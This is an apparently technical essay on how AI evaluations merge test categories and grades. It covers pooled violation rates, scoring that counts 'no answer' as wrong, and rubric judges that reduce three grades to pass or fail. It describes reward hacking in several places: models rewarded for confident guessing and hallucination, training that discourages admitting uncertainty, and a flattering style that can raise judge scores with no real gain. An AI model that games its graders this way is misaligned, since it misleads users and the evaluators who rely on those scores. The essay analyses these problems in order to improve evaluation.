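The statistical case for merging is strongest when each category has few prompts. The standard error of a measured violation rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ is the number of independent prompts. With 1,200 prompts and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.40 percentage points. Splitting the test into twelve hazards of 100 prompts, each with the same true rate, raises it to 1.4 points per hazard, with only about two violations expected in each.

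A reader of the twelve separate results would see differences between hazards that don't exist. If the true rate is 2% for every hazard, there is an 82% chance that at least one hazard will have no violations and a 47% chance that at least one will have five or more. A developer could easily spend a month repairing a hazard with five violations and neglect one with none. Pooling the results would avoid this mistake and lose no information about the rate, because the total is a sufficient statistic when all the rates are equal.

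The case for merging is weaker when the aim is to rule out a danger. If a test of $n$ prompts finds no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives about $3/n$. With no violations in 1,200 prompts, 100 for each of twelve hazards, the limit on the pooled rate is about 0.25%, but the limit for any single hazard is about 3%. For the limits to hold for all twelve hazards together at 95% confidence, each must be about 5%.

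The pooled limit gives no extra assurance about a particular hazard unless the hazards have similar rates. If eleven of the twelve hazards have a true rate of zero and the twelfth has a rate of 3%, the pooled rate is 0.25%. To bring the limit for each hazard down to 0.25%, evaluators would need 1,200 prompts on each, or 14,400 in total. Even AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard can only give a limit of about 0.3%, three times its cutoff for the best grade.

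### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating one rate for all twelve categories and estimating each category's rate independently. Evaluators estimate a separate rate for each category but move it towards the overall average, and further when the category has little data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on deciding when an evaluation has enough data, finds such estimates more stable than either extreme, particularly when some groups have many more results than others.

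A simple version treats the overall average $\mu$ as if it were the result of $m$ extra prompts in each category. With $x$ violations in $n$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{x + m\mu}{n+m} = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{x}{n} + \frac{m}{n+m}\cdot\mu.$$

$m$ comes from the data. If the categories differ no more than chance would explain, $m$ is very large and the result is complete pooling. If they differ widely, $m$ is small and each category's estimate stays close to its own observed rate. With an average rate of 2%, $m = 100$ corresponds to true rates with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points.

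| Result for one hazard | Separate estimate | Partial pooling, $m=100$ | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 violations in 100 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 8 violations in 100 | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 80 violations in 1,000 | 8% | 7.5% | 2% |

Researchers have already used the method in a safety study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of five biology tasks in which some novices had a language model and others had only the internet. The researchers compared statistical models that treated the tasks separately with ones that partially pooled them, and chose a partially pooled model because it best predicted data left out of the fit.

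*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) warns that pooled estimates for subgroups usually vary less but may be biased, which matters most for large subgroups that could have been measured well on their own. Bias also matters when a category really is unusual. Suppose the hazard with 8 violations in 100 is weapons, and the developer will withhold a model whose true violation rate for weapons is above 6%. The separate estimate of 8% is above that limit, but the partially pooled estimate of 5% is below it.

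The new estimate of 5% isn't enough to justify releasing the model, because under the same assumptions there is still a 24% chance that the true rate is above the 6% limit. If holding the model means a loss of 10 and releasing one that exceeds the limit means a loss of 100, the expected loss from release is 24, so the developer should hold. The developer can still do this calculation after partial pooling because each hazard keeps its own estimate and uncertainty.

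Evaluators can also limit which categories influence one another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between subdomains of the same domain but treats the domains as independent. A similar arrangement could let test results on chemical weapons affect the estimate for biological weapons, and vice versa, while a good record on defamation would affect neither estimate.

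### When a later model breaks the pattern

Two categories that correlate across one sample of models may not correlate across later models. The 100 models in Ai2's sample all came out by March 2025, about a year and a half before Ai2 published BenchMIRT. Ai2 warns that its results may not hold for newer models, and that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

WMDP scores follow general reasoning closely, but an evaluator who dropped WMDP and estimated dangerous knowledge from reasoning tests could misjudge the models whose WMDP scores matter most. The correlation probably exists because models that learn more in general also learn more about weapons, and a developer could change that through its choice of training data. If it removed the dangerous material, the model could reason well and know little about weapons, so the estimate would overstate its dangerous knowledge.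 If it added specialized biology data, the model could have far more dangerous knowledge than its general reasoning suggests.

Some evidence suggests that relations between categories change as models develop. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models performed less evenly across clusters than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models performed more evenly. In two OLMo 2 models, this evenness, measured as Harmony, first fell and then rose with further training, while average accuracy improved only slightly. A pattern found in one model family or stage of training may therefore not hold in another.

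*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and finds no proportion of questions that is always safe to remove. Whether a question is redundant depends on which models took the test. The review recommends checking shortened tests on models not used to design them, and running a category directly if its results can't be predicted reliably from the others.

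The estimates can be unstable even for current models, because far fewer models take tests than people do. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data on which the standard methods are based. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the instability by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 HarmBench questions that were most discriminating in one half had only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that penalize extreme estimates raised the figure to 76%.

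### Rankings and rare failures

Researchers usually test a merge or a shorter benchmark by checking whether it keeps the models in the same order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten questions, chosen to suit each model, reproduced the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This helps a developer compare successive versions of a model during training, but is little help to someone looking for a rare and severe failure.

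A rank correlation can stay high even when one model's result is completely wrong. If a short test ranks the worst of 100 models first but keeps the other 99 in the right order, its rank correlation with the correct ranking is still 0.94.

The way these methods choose questions makes such a mistake more likely. In the two-parameter version, the information a question gives about a model's ability is

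$$I_j = a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j),$$

where $P_j$ is the model's chance of passing. For a given discrimination, a question that the model passes half the time is about 25 times as informative as one that it passes 99% of the time. A short test for ranking models will therefore tend to leave out questions that almost every model passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 questions before they started, because they had no answers or because every model got the same result. That was reasonable for comparing those models, but a question that every current model passes may be the one that a later model fails.

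This affects safety tests in particular, because many models already score close to the maximum, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes. Stewart and colleagues set aside three other HELM Safety tests with average pass rates of 92% to 94% because they no longer separated the models. Someone choosing the best model can ignore these tests, but someone deciding whether to release a model may still need to examine the few prompts the model fails.

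Random selection would not solve the problem if the test stayed very short. If a model violates the standard on 2% of prompts, ten random prompts have only an 18% chance of revealing a violation. Anyone who knows which questions best expose unsafe models could also deliberately remove those questions and publish an easier test. Ai2 acknowledges this risk but considers the added transparency worth it.

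An evaluator can rank models with a short test and still keep a separate set of prompts for each hazard that could block a release. The size of each set should depend on the failure rate that would matter. Ruling out a rate above 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 prompts without a violation, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These numbers apply even if the hazard's failure rate closely tracked those of the other hazards in earlier models.

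## Counting "no answer" as a wrong answer

Evaluations can merge grades as well as test categories. A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or give no answer, for example by replying that it doesn't know. Accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly, merges the last two outcomes. The difference matters to users because a wrong answer can mislead someone who relies on it, while a missing answer only means that they have to look elsewhere.

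### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly and as few as possible incorrectly. Graders therefore record whether each question was answered correctly, answered incorrectly or not attempted, but people often quote only the accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied a research paper of the same name, compares two of the company's models on the test.

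| | Correct, % | Wrong, % | No answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. But for every 100 questions, it gives two more correct answers than the other model and 49 more wrong ones. Suppose a wrong answer costs a user $k$ times as much as a correct one gains, with no answer counting as zero. The first model is then better if

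$$22 - 26k > 24 - 75k, \quad \text{or} \quad k > \frac{2}{49} \approx 0.04.$$

The model with the higher accuracy is therefore the one that almost every user should reject. The exceptions are users who can check answers with almost no effort, such as a programmer with automatic tests.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that counting "no answer" as wrong helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They prove that producing valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, so errors are likely wherever facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of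 birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But under accuracy, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and no answer scores zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. This holds even for a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The effect is larger on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 40 answers out of 100 scores 40 if it leaves the rest blank, but can expect 55 if it guesses among four options each time.

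Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. These include the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors may earn 5 or 6.

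Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reran the SimpleQA comparison with and without an instruction to always answer.

| | Correct, % | Wrong, % | No answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to answer | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
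| o4-mini, instructed to answer | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate, so o4-mini led without the instruction because it guessed more often. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, but that was enough to reverse the ranking.

### What developers train for

In the cases on test categories, a merge mainly affected what readers knew about a model. Blackwell's theorem also takes the model's condition as given. But developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so a merged score can change the next model.

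The link is most direct when the benchmark supplies the training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a method called GRPO. GRPO samples several replies to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero.

Suppose a group of eight replies has one correct answer, five wrong ones and two that say "I don't know". The next table shows each reply's reward minus the group average, before any scaling.

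| Reply | No penalty for errors | Penalty of 1 for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.5 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages the model from admitting it doesn't know as much as it discourages an error. With a penalty of 1, training encourages the admission, because the model's answers to this problem are usually wrong. If four replies were correct and two wrong, the admission would score below average again and training would discourage it.

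How much this incentive affects finished models is less certain. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although the older o4-mini beats it on SimpleQA accuracy, so a developer can still choose to release a model with a lower accuracy score. Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and the company's newer model looks better under the scoring they recommend. The mathematical point about guessing doesn't depend on either fact.

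### A penalty based on a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $L$ and no answer earns 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero exactly when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the test designer sets $L/(1+L) = t$, which gives

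$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 preprint has 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version. A designer can get the same incentives by giving 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for no answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting $t$ from these scores and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty scores.

Applied to OpenAI's original SimpleQA figures, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions.

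| Threshold | Penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

With any of the three penalties, a model that never answered would outscore both models. This is a little unfair to them, because they weren't told the penalty before the test. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess when errors aren't penalized and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as a student does in an exam with negative marking.

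Kalai and colleagues tested this in early 2026 on four models that were then among the strongest. The table below shows the SimpleQA results. The wrong and unanswered shares follow from the published scores. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct, % | Wrong, % | No answer, % | Net score, penalty unstated | Net score, penalty stated |
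|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 7 | 14 |

When the prompt doesn't state the penalty, Claude ranks last by accuracy but second by net score. When it does, all four models improve, but Claude falls to last by net score because GPT-5 and Grok gain more. The unstated version is more useful to a buyer whose users will type bare questions, and the stated version to a company that writes its own instructions for the model. The researchers used default settings and didn't control for cost, so the order of the models is only a rough guide.

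The researchers also tried a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and judged whether the two answers agreed, and the system withheld the answer if they didn't. With bare questions, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every net score. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its net score rose from 5 to 28. A developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less informative because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding one.

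### Benchmarks that separate errors from missing answers

Some newer tests do penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its developer, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, but gives no numerical threshold. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The company also publishes accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get fully right.

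The next table shows four of the 36 models in the November 2025 results. The shares of wrong answers, and all index values except the first, are approximations calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index. Claude 4.5 Haiku also ranked above GPT-5 on the index, with less than half as many correct answers. Haiku's lead depends heavily on the penalty for errors. GPT-5 would rank higher if a wrong answer subtracted less than about 0.8 of what a correct answer adds, whereas Claude 4.1 Opus overtakes GPT-5 at a penalty of only about 0.16.

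More recent results show that a model with a high hallucination rate can still have a high index. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on this test in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions it didn't get right, so at most about 39% of its answers were wrong. Its index would therefore be at least 18, far above the best score of November 2025. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate would probably think much worse of the model.

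Other tests set higher penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adds an "I don't know" option to GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests, MedQA and GPQA, and states the penalty in the prompt. One version deducts 100 points for an error, which raises the confidence threshold to about 99%.

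Developers have started to report such scores too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this score better than accuracy but not suitable for every use.

### Choosing a penalty

How much harm an error does depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry, and no single penalty suits both errors. They argue that a stated threshold is fair to the models even if the designer picks it arbitrarily, because every model is given the same rule. But that doesn't help a reader for whom errors do more or less harm than the threshold assumes.

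A score with a fixed penalty for wrong answers also merges categories. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, and so would a model with 48% correct, 52% wrong and no unanswered questions. A user who loses half as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer would prefer the second model, by 22 to 9. A user who loses three times as much as they gain would prefer the first, by −56 to −108, though using neither would be better still, at 0.

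Evaluators who report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers don't have to choose a single penalty for wrong answers. Each reader can compute $c - kw$, where $c$ is the share correct, $w$ is the share wrong, and $k$ is the penalty that reader would give a wrong answer.

| Cost of an error relative to a correct answer | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | o4-mini |
| 0.04 to 0.85 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
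| Above 0.85 | Neither |

The three shares still describe the model's behavior under one set of instructions. The model might leave more questions unanswered if the instructions stated a penalty of 9, so a reader with a $k$ of 9 would ideally see the shares from such a run. Evaluators could publish the shares at a few stated penalties, including zero.

### Models that answer too little

Penalizing wrong answers can also reward models for not answering. A model that never answered would score zero on the Omniscience Index and rank fourth of the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice, because the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

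Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found much more extreme behavior in small open models. Moon gave factual questions to 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and stated a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt. The versions left an average of 20% of the questions unanswered. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

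The threshold had almost no effect on this result, even though the models appeared to be obeying it. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the unanswered share by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models answer slightly more often, the opposite of what the rule requires. The four stronger models tested by Kalai and colleagues did answer less often as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

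Evaluators could use the three shares to spot a model that hardly ever answers, but to tell whether the answers it withheld were correct, they need to know what it would have said. In Moon's test, one model declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and when it had to answer those questions, it got 32% of them right. Some caution was justified, but the model also withheld about 150 correct answers.

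### Acting on confidence

To follow a stated threshold, a model must form a usable estimate of its chance of being right and compare it with the threshold. Moon tested the comparison separately by showing models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule. The small models' choices still barely changed with the threshold.

A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon had each model answer every question and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert that response into a probability of being correct, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% and got 82% right. The outside threshold earned a net score of about 18 points per 100 questions,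 compared with 5 for the "I abstain" line, but it was less reliable on unfamiliar material. When Moon set it up with one collection of questions and used it on another, it scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than never answering would have.

Training on the penalty may not solve the problem either. Moon trained a model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding a request to keep replies to a few words raised that to at least 93%. A developer that trains for a better penalized score could therefore get a model that reacts to the wording of the test. Moon ran this experiment mainly on one small model, and a second model did better, so other training methods may work.

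### What counts as no answer

Grading with three separate outcomes still merges some answers that differ. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" because it has no category for hedged guesses and treats all errors as equally serious, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one invented throughout. AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade for answers that are nearly right but not detailed enough, though its index gives them zero, the same as no answer.

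Evaluators may also have to split "no answer" into separate categories. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, hold back when they shouldn't act. In 17.8% of the runs where they should hold back, the agents took no harmful step but also didn't tell the user anything was wrong. The benchmark counts these runs as failures, since the user has nothing to act on. Giving these runs half credit hardly changes the order of the 17 models (the rank correlation with the original is 0.958), but full credit lowers the correlation to 0.809 and raises one model's score by 24 points.

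Even for short factual questions, the share of replies counted as unanswered depends on the grading method. Moon compared a language-model grader that judged each reply's content with a rule that looked for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. For one tested model, the grader counted 20% of replies as unanswered, while the rule counted only 1%. The grader agreed with human labels far more often, so a report that gives all three shares should also say how the evaluators identified missing answers.

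## Reducing a judge's three grades to pass or fail

Grading a medical reply or a mathematical argument usually takes closer reading than looking up the answer to a short factual question. Developers therefore often have a second language model, called a judge, do the grading using a list of criteria called a rubric. The judge might grade each criterion as met, partly met or not met, but many training methods merge the last two grades into "fail". In the single-author preprint *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) works out which changes in a model this merge hides, and which would stay hidden however many grades the judge used.

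### From verdicts to rewards

A judge's verdicts can serve as the reward in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common arrangement. The judge gives criterion $k$ a verdict $g_k$ of 1 or 0, and the rubric gives it a weight $w_k$. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

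A reply that meets two of three equally weighted criteria earns 2/3. The training method GRPO then reinforces the replies with above-average rewards. *QUBRIC* (2026) combines two such average scores, one over criteria written for the prompt and one over general criteria such as safety and factuality.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model to write research reports. The developers first scored each criterion 1 if fully met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if unmet. They removed the middle grade because they found that judges agreed less about it, both with one another and with human experts. A partly met requirement now earns nothing, and a partly present fault brings the full penalty.

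### A stretch around the pass mark

Cole treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. For reply $i$ and criterion $j$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a factor that all the criteria share, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly criterion $j$ depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. The reply passes the criterion if $S_{ij}$ is above the pass mark $\tau_j$. Cole assumes that the scores are normally distributed, but not that the shared factor is true quality. The model is close to item response theory, with $\lambda_j$ corresponding to the discrimination parameter. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also treats a rubric's criteria as signs of one underlying quality, and uses that assumption to combine verdicts into a reward.

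A stretch moves every score towards or away from the pass mark in proportion to its distance from it. With a factor $d$ above zero, a score $s$ becomes

$$\tau_j + d(s - \tau_j).$$

A score that was above the pass mark stays above it, and a score that was below stays below, so no pass-or-fail verdict changes.

Suppose the pass mark is 0, the cutoff between "partly met" and "not met" is −1, and the scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The next table shows what happens if a later version of the model has scores twice or half as far from the pass mark. In the last column, a partly met criterion gets half credit.

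| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Met, % | Partly met, % | Not met, % | Average reward, pass or fail | Average reward, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 1 | 31 | 38 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Stretched twofold | −1 | 2 | 31 | 19 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Squeezed by half | −0.25 | 0.5 | 31 | 62 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The pass rate is 31% in all three cases, although the share of replies that miss the criterion completely ranges from 7% to 50%.

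This can matter a great deal to users. Suppose the criterion requires a medical reply to warn of a dangerous side effect, and that a missing warning counts as a loss of 10 and an incomplete one as a loss of 1. The average loss per reply is then about 3.5 for the original model and about 5.2 for the stretched one. A developer who sees only their pass rates has no basis for choosing between them. Picking one at random gives an average loss of about 4.3, so the merge has a decision loss of nearly 0.9 per reply.

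Training on pass or fail gives the stretch no extra reward but doesn't discourage it either. If a developer also penalized long replies, for example, the model could drop its incomplete warnings without losing reward on this criterion.

### What a second cutoff adds

Cole's first theorem shows that the verdicts on other criteria cannot expose a stretch, even through changes in which criteria a reply passes together. The theorem concerns the joint verdict distribution, which gives the frequency of every possible combination of verdicts across the criteria.

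Let $\mu$ be the vector of average scores before a change in the model and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes how widely the scores vary and how they vary together. Let $\mu^{\dagger}$ and $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ be the same after the change. If every criterion is pass or fail and the scores are normal both times, the joint verdict distribution stays the same exactly when there is a diagonal matrix $D$, with positive entries on the diagonal, such that

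$$\mu^{\dagger} - \tau = D(\mu - \tau), \qquad \Sigma^{\dagger} = D\Sigma D.$$

Each diagonal entry of $D$ is the stretch factor for one criterion. Seven pass-or-fail criteria can each be stretched by a different factor without changing the frequency of any combination of verdicts. But if criterion $j$ has at least three grades with fixed cutoffs, the theorem requires $D_{jj} = 1$, which means no stretch.

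For one criterion with normally distributed scores, a pass rate shows only how many standard deviations the pass mark is from the mean. If 31% of replies pass, the pass mark is half a standard deviation above the mean. With a pass mark of 0, the mean could be −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, or −1 with a standard deviation of 2.

The share of replies in the lowest grade places the second cutoff in the same way. In the original case, 31% of replies are in that grade, so the lower cutoff is half a standard deviation below the average, and the two cutoffs are one standard deviation apart. They are also 1 apart on the score scale, so the standard deviation is 1. After the stretch, half the replies are in the lowest grade, which puts the lower cutoff at the average. The cutoffs are now half a standard deviation apart, so the standard deviation is 2.

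Covariances also depend on the correlations between scores on different criteria. For given pass rates, the share of replies that pass both of two criteria rises with the correlation between their scores, so the verdicts determine that correlation too. A stretch doesn't change any correlation, so the other criteria can't be used to detect it.

Education researchers had already used the same reasoning about cutoffs on school tests. Schools often publish only the share of students at each level, such as Basic, Proficient and Advanced. *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments of Continuous Test Score* (Reardon, Shear and colleagues, 2016) explains how to recover averages and standard deviations on the original scale from at least three levels, if the cutoffs are known and the scores are normally distributed. In simulations with groups of 100 students, the typical error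 in a group's average was 0.107 standard deviations, compared with about 0.094 when using the full scores. The simulations used four or six levels, so the error with three would probably be slightly larger.

The method depends on the cutoffs staying fixed. If the judge in the example becomes stricter and moves the lower cutoff from −1 to −0.5, the unstretched scores also give 31% met, 19% partly met and 50% not met. A reader who believed the cutoff was still at −1 would wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

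Cole found signs of such movement. After allowing for the trained model's general improvement, the largest drift in a cutoff was 0.236 on one set of problems and 0.203 on another, while sampling noise was typically below 0.04. In the example, raising the lower cutoff by 0.236 would look like a stretch of about 1.3 times. A monitor therefore has to check the judge as well as the model, for instance by having the judge periodically regrade a fixed set of old replies.

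If the assumptions hold, a fourth grade removes no further stretch, because two cutoffs already determine the average and the standard deviation. It could still help check the assumptions. Any three shares on a single criterion fit some normal distribution exactly, so they can't show that the scores aren't normal, but four shares can.

### Fourteen constructed stretches

Cole trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems from MATH-500, university science problems from SciBench, and health questions from HealthBench. The judge was a larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B. It graded seven criteria for mathematics and science and four for health. Cole did not use the correct answers in training or in analyzing the verdicts.

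Cole estimated the cutoffs and the distribution of scores for mathematics and science from 8,192 early replies in each subject. The judge had used the middle grade for about 17% of its verdicts. Cole then stretched one criterion at a time in the fitted model, for 14 tests in total, and measured the change in the frequencies of the verdict combinations by total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no combination occurs in both. For the twofold stretch in the example, it is 0.19.

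With pass or fail, the distance was zero in all 14 tests. The theorem guarantees this result, so it confirms that the calculation was right but is not new evidence about judges. With three grades and a stretch of 1.5 times, the distance ranged from 0.023 to 0.115 for mathematics and from 0.025 to 0.112 for science.

These distances are small. Even for the largest, a person who saw the grades for one reply and had to say whether it came from the original or the stretched distribution would be right at most 56% of the time. Reliable detection therefore takes many replies. With 1,024 replies and a 5% false alarm rate, a statistical test detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time in every mathematics test and at least 97.7% of the time in every science test.

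Cole calls these figures an upper benchmark because the test had the exact distributions before and after the stretch. A real monitor would have to estimate the earlier distribution from data and wouldn't know which stretch to look for. Each step of Cole's training runs also produced 1,024 replies, but with 16 for each of 64 prompts, they are probably less informative than 1,024 independent replies.

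Cole also applied the stretches directly to individual replies' scores to check that the effect didn't come only from the fitted distributions. Again, no pass-or-fail verdict changed, and with three grades the distances ranged from 0.070 to 0.276.

### Changes that extra grades can't reveal

A judge's grades can't show changes within a single grade. Suppose that in the example every score below −1 ends up twice as far from −1 as before, and the other scores stay the same. The shares are still 31% met, 38% partly met and 31% not met. But the share of replies scoring below −2 rises from 7% to 16%, which would matter if scores that low mean dangerous advice rather than a missing detail. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the new scores are no longer normally distributed. Another cutoff at −2 would reveal this change, but it wouldn't reveal smaller changes within the new grades.

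A second kind of change cannot be detected however finely the judge grades. If a model really improves, the shared factor rises, and the score on each criterion rises in proportion to $\lambda_j$. With $\lambda$ equal to 0.8 on one criterion and 0.4 on another, a rise of 0.5 in the shared factor raises the scores by 0.4 and 0.2. If the model instead learns a confident, flattering style that raises the two scores by the same amounts, the distribution of scores is the same as after a real improvement, so even exact scores would not distinguish the two. If the style raised both scores by 0.3, the verdicts would differ from those after a real improvement, and enough replies would reveal the difference.

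To show how large the hidden difference could be, Cole constructed two versions of the mathematics model. The shared factor rose in one and fell in the other, where a lift of this kind made up for the fall. The two versions had the same rewards and the same frequency for each of the 2,187 combinations of three grades on seven criteria, but Cole estimated that their accuracy on the actual problems would differ by about 18 percentage points. No test that used only the verdicts could have detected this difference more often than it raised false alarms.

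Such lifts could arise if a judge's general impression of a reply affects its grades on every criterion, which researchers who study human graders call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that judges show halo effects more than trained humans do when marking essays, but it treats the question as unresolved until someone repeats the comparison.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a related problem in actual training runs. They trained models on medical and science questions with a fairly accurate judge, then had stronger judges compare each model before and after training. The stronger judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original when they didn't. Training had mainly improved completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness had declined. A developer who looked only at the rubric scores would have made the same mistake, although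 these uneven gains differ from the lift that Cole describes.

In both cases, the remedy is evidence from outside the judge's verdicts. Cole suggests comparing answers with known solutions, using an independent judge, or reading the replies. Unusual patterns in the verdicts can help evaluators decide when to make these checks, but they don't prove that something is wrong, since a model can improve on some criteria but not others.

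### How well the model fits actual training

Cole's definition of ordinary improvement allows only for changes in the average and spread of the shared factor. Cole tested it by predicting how verdicts would change during training and comparing the prediction errors with those from assuming no change. Lower values are better in every column of the next table.

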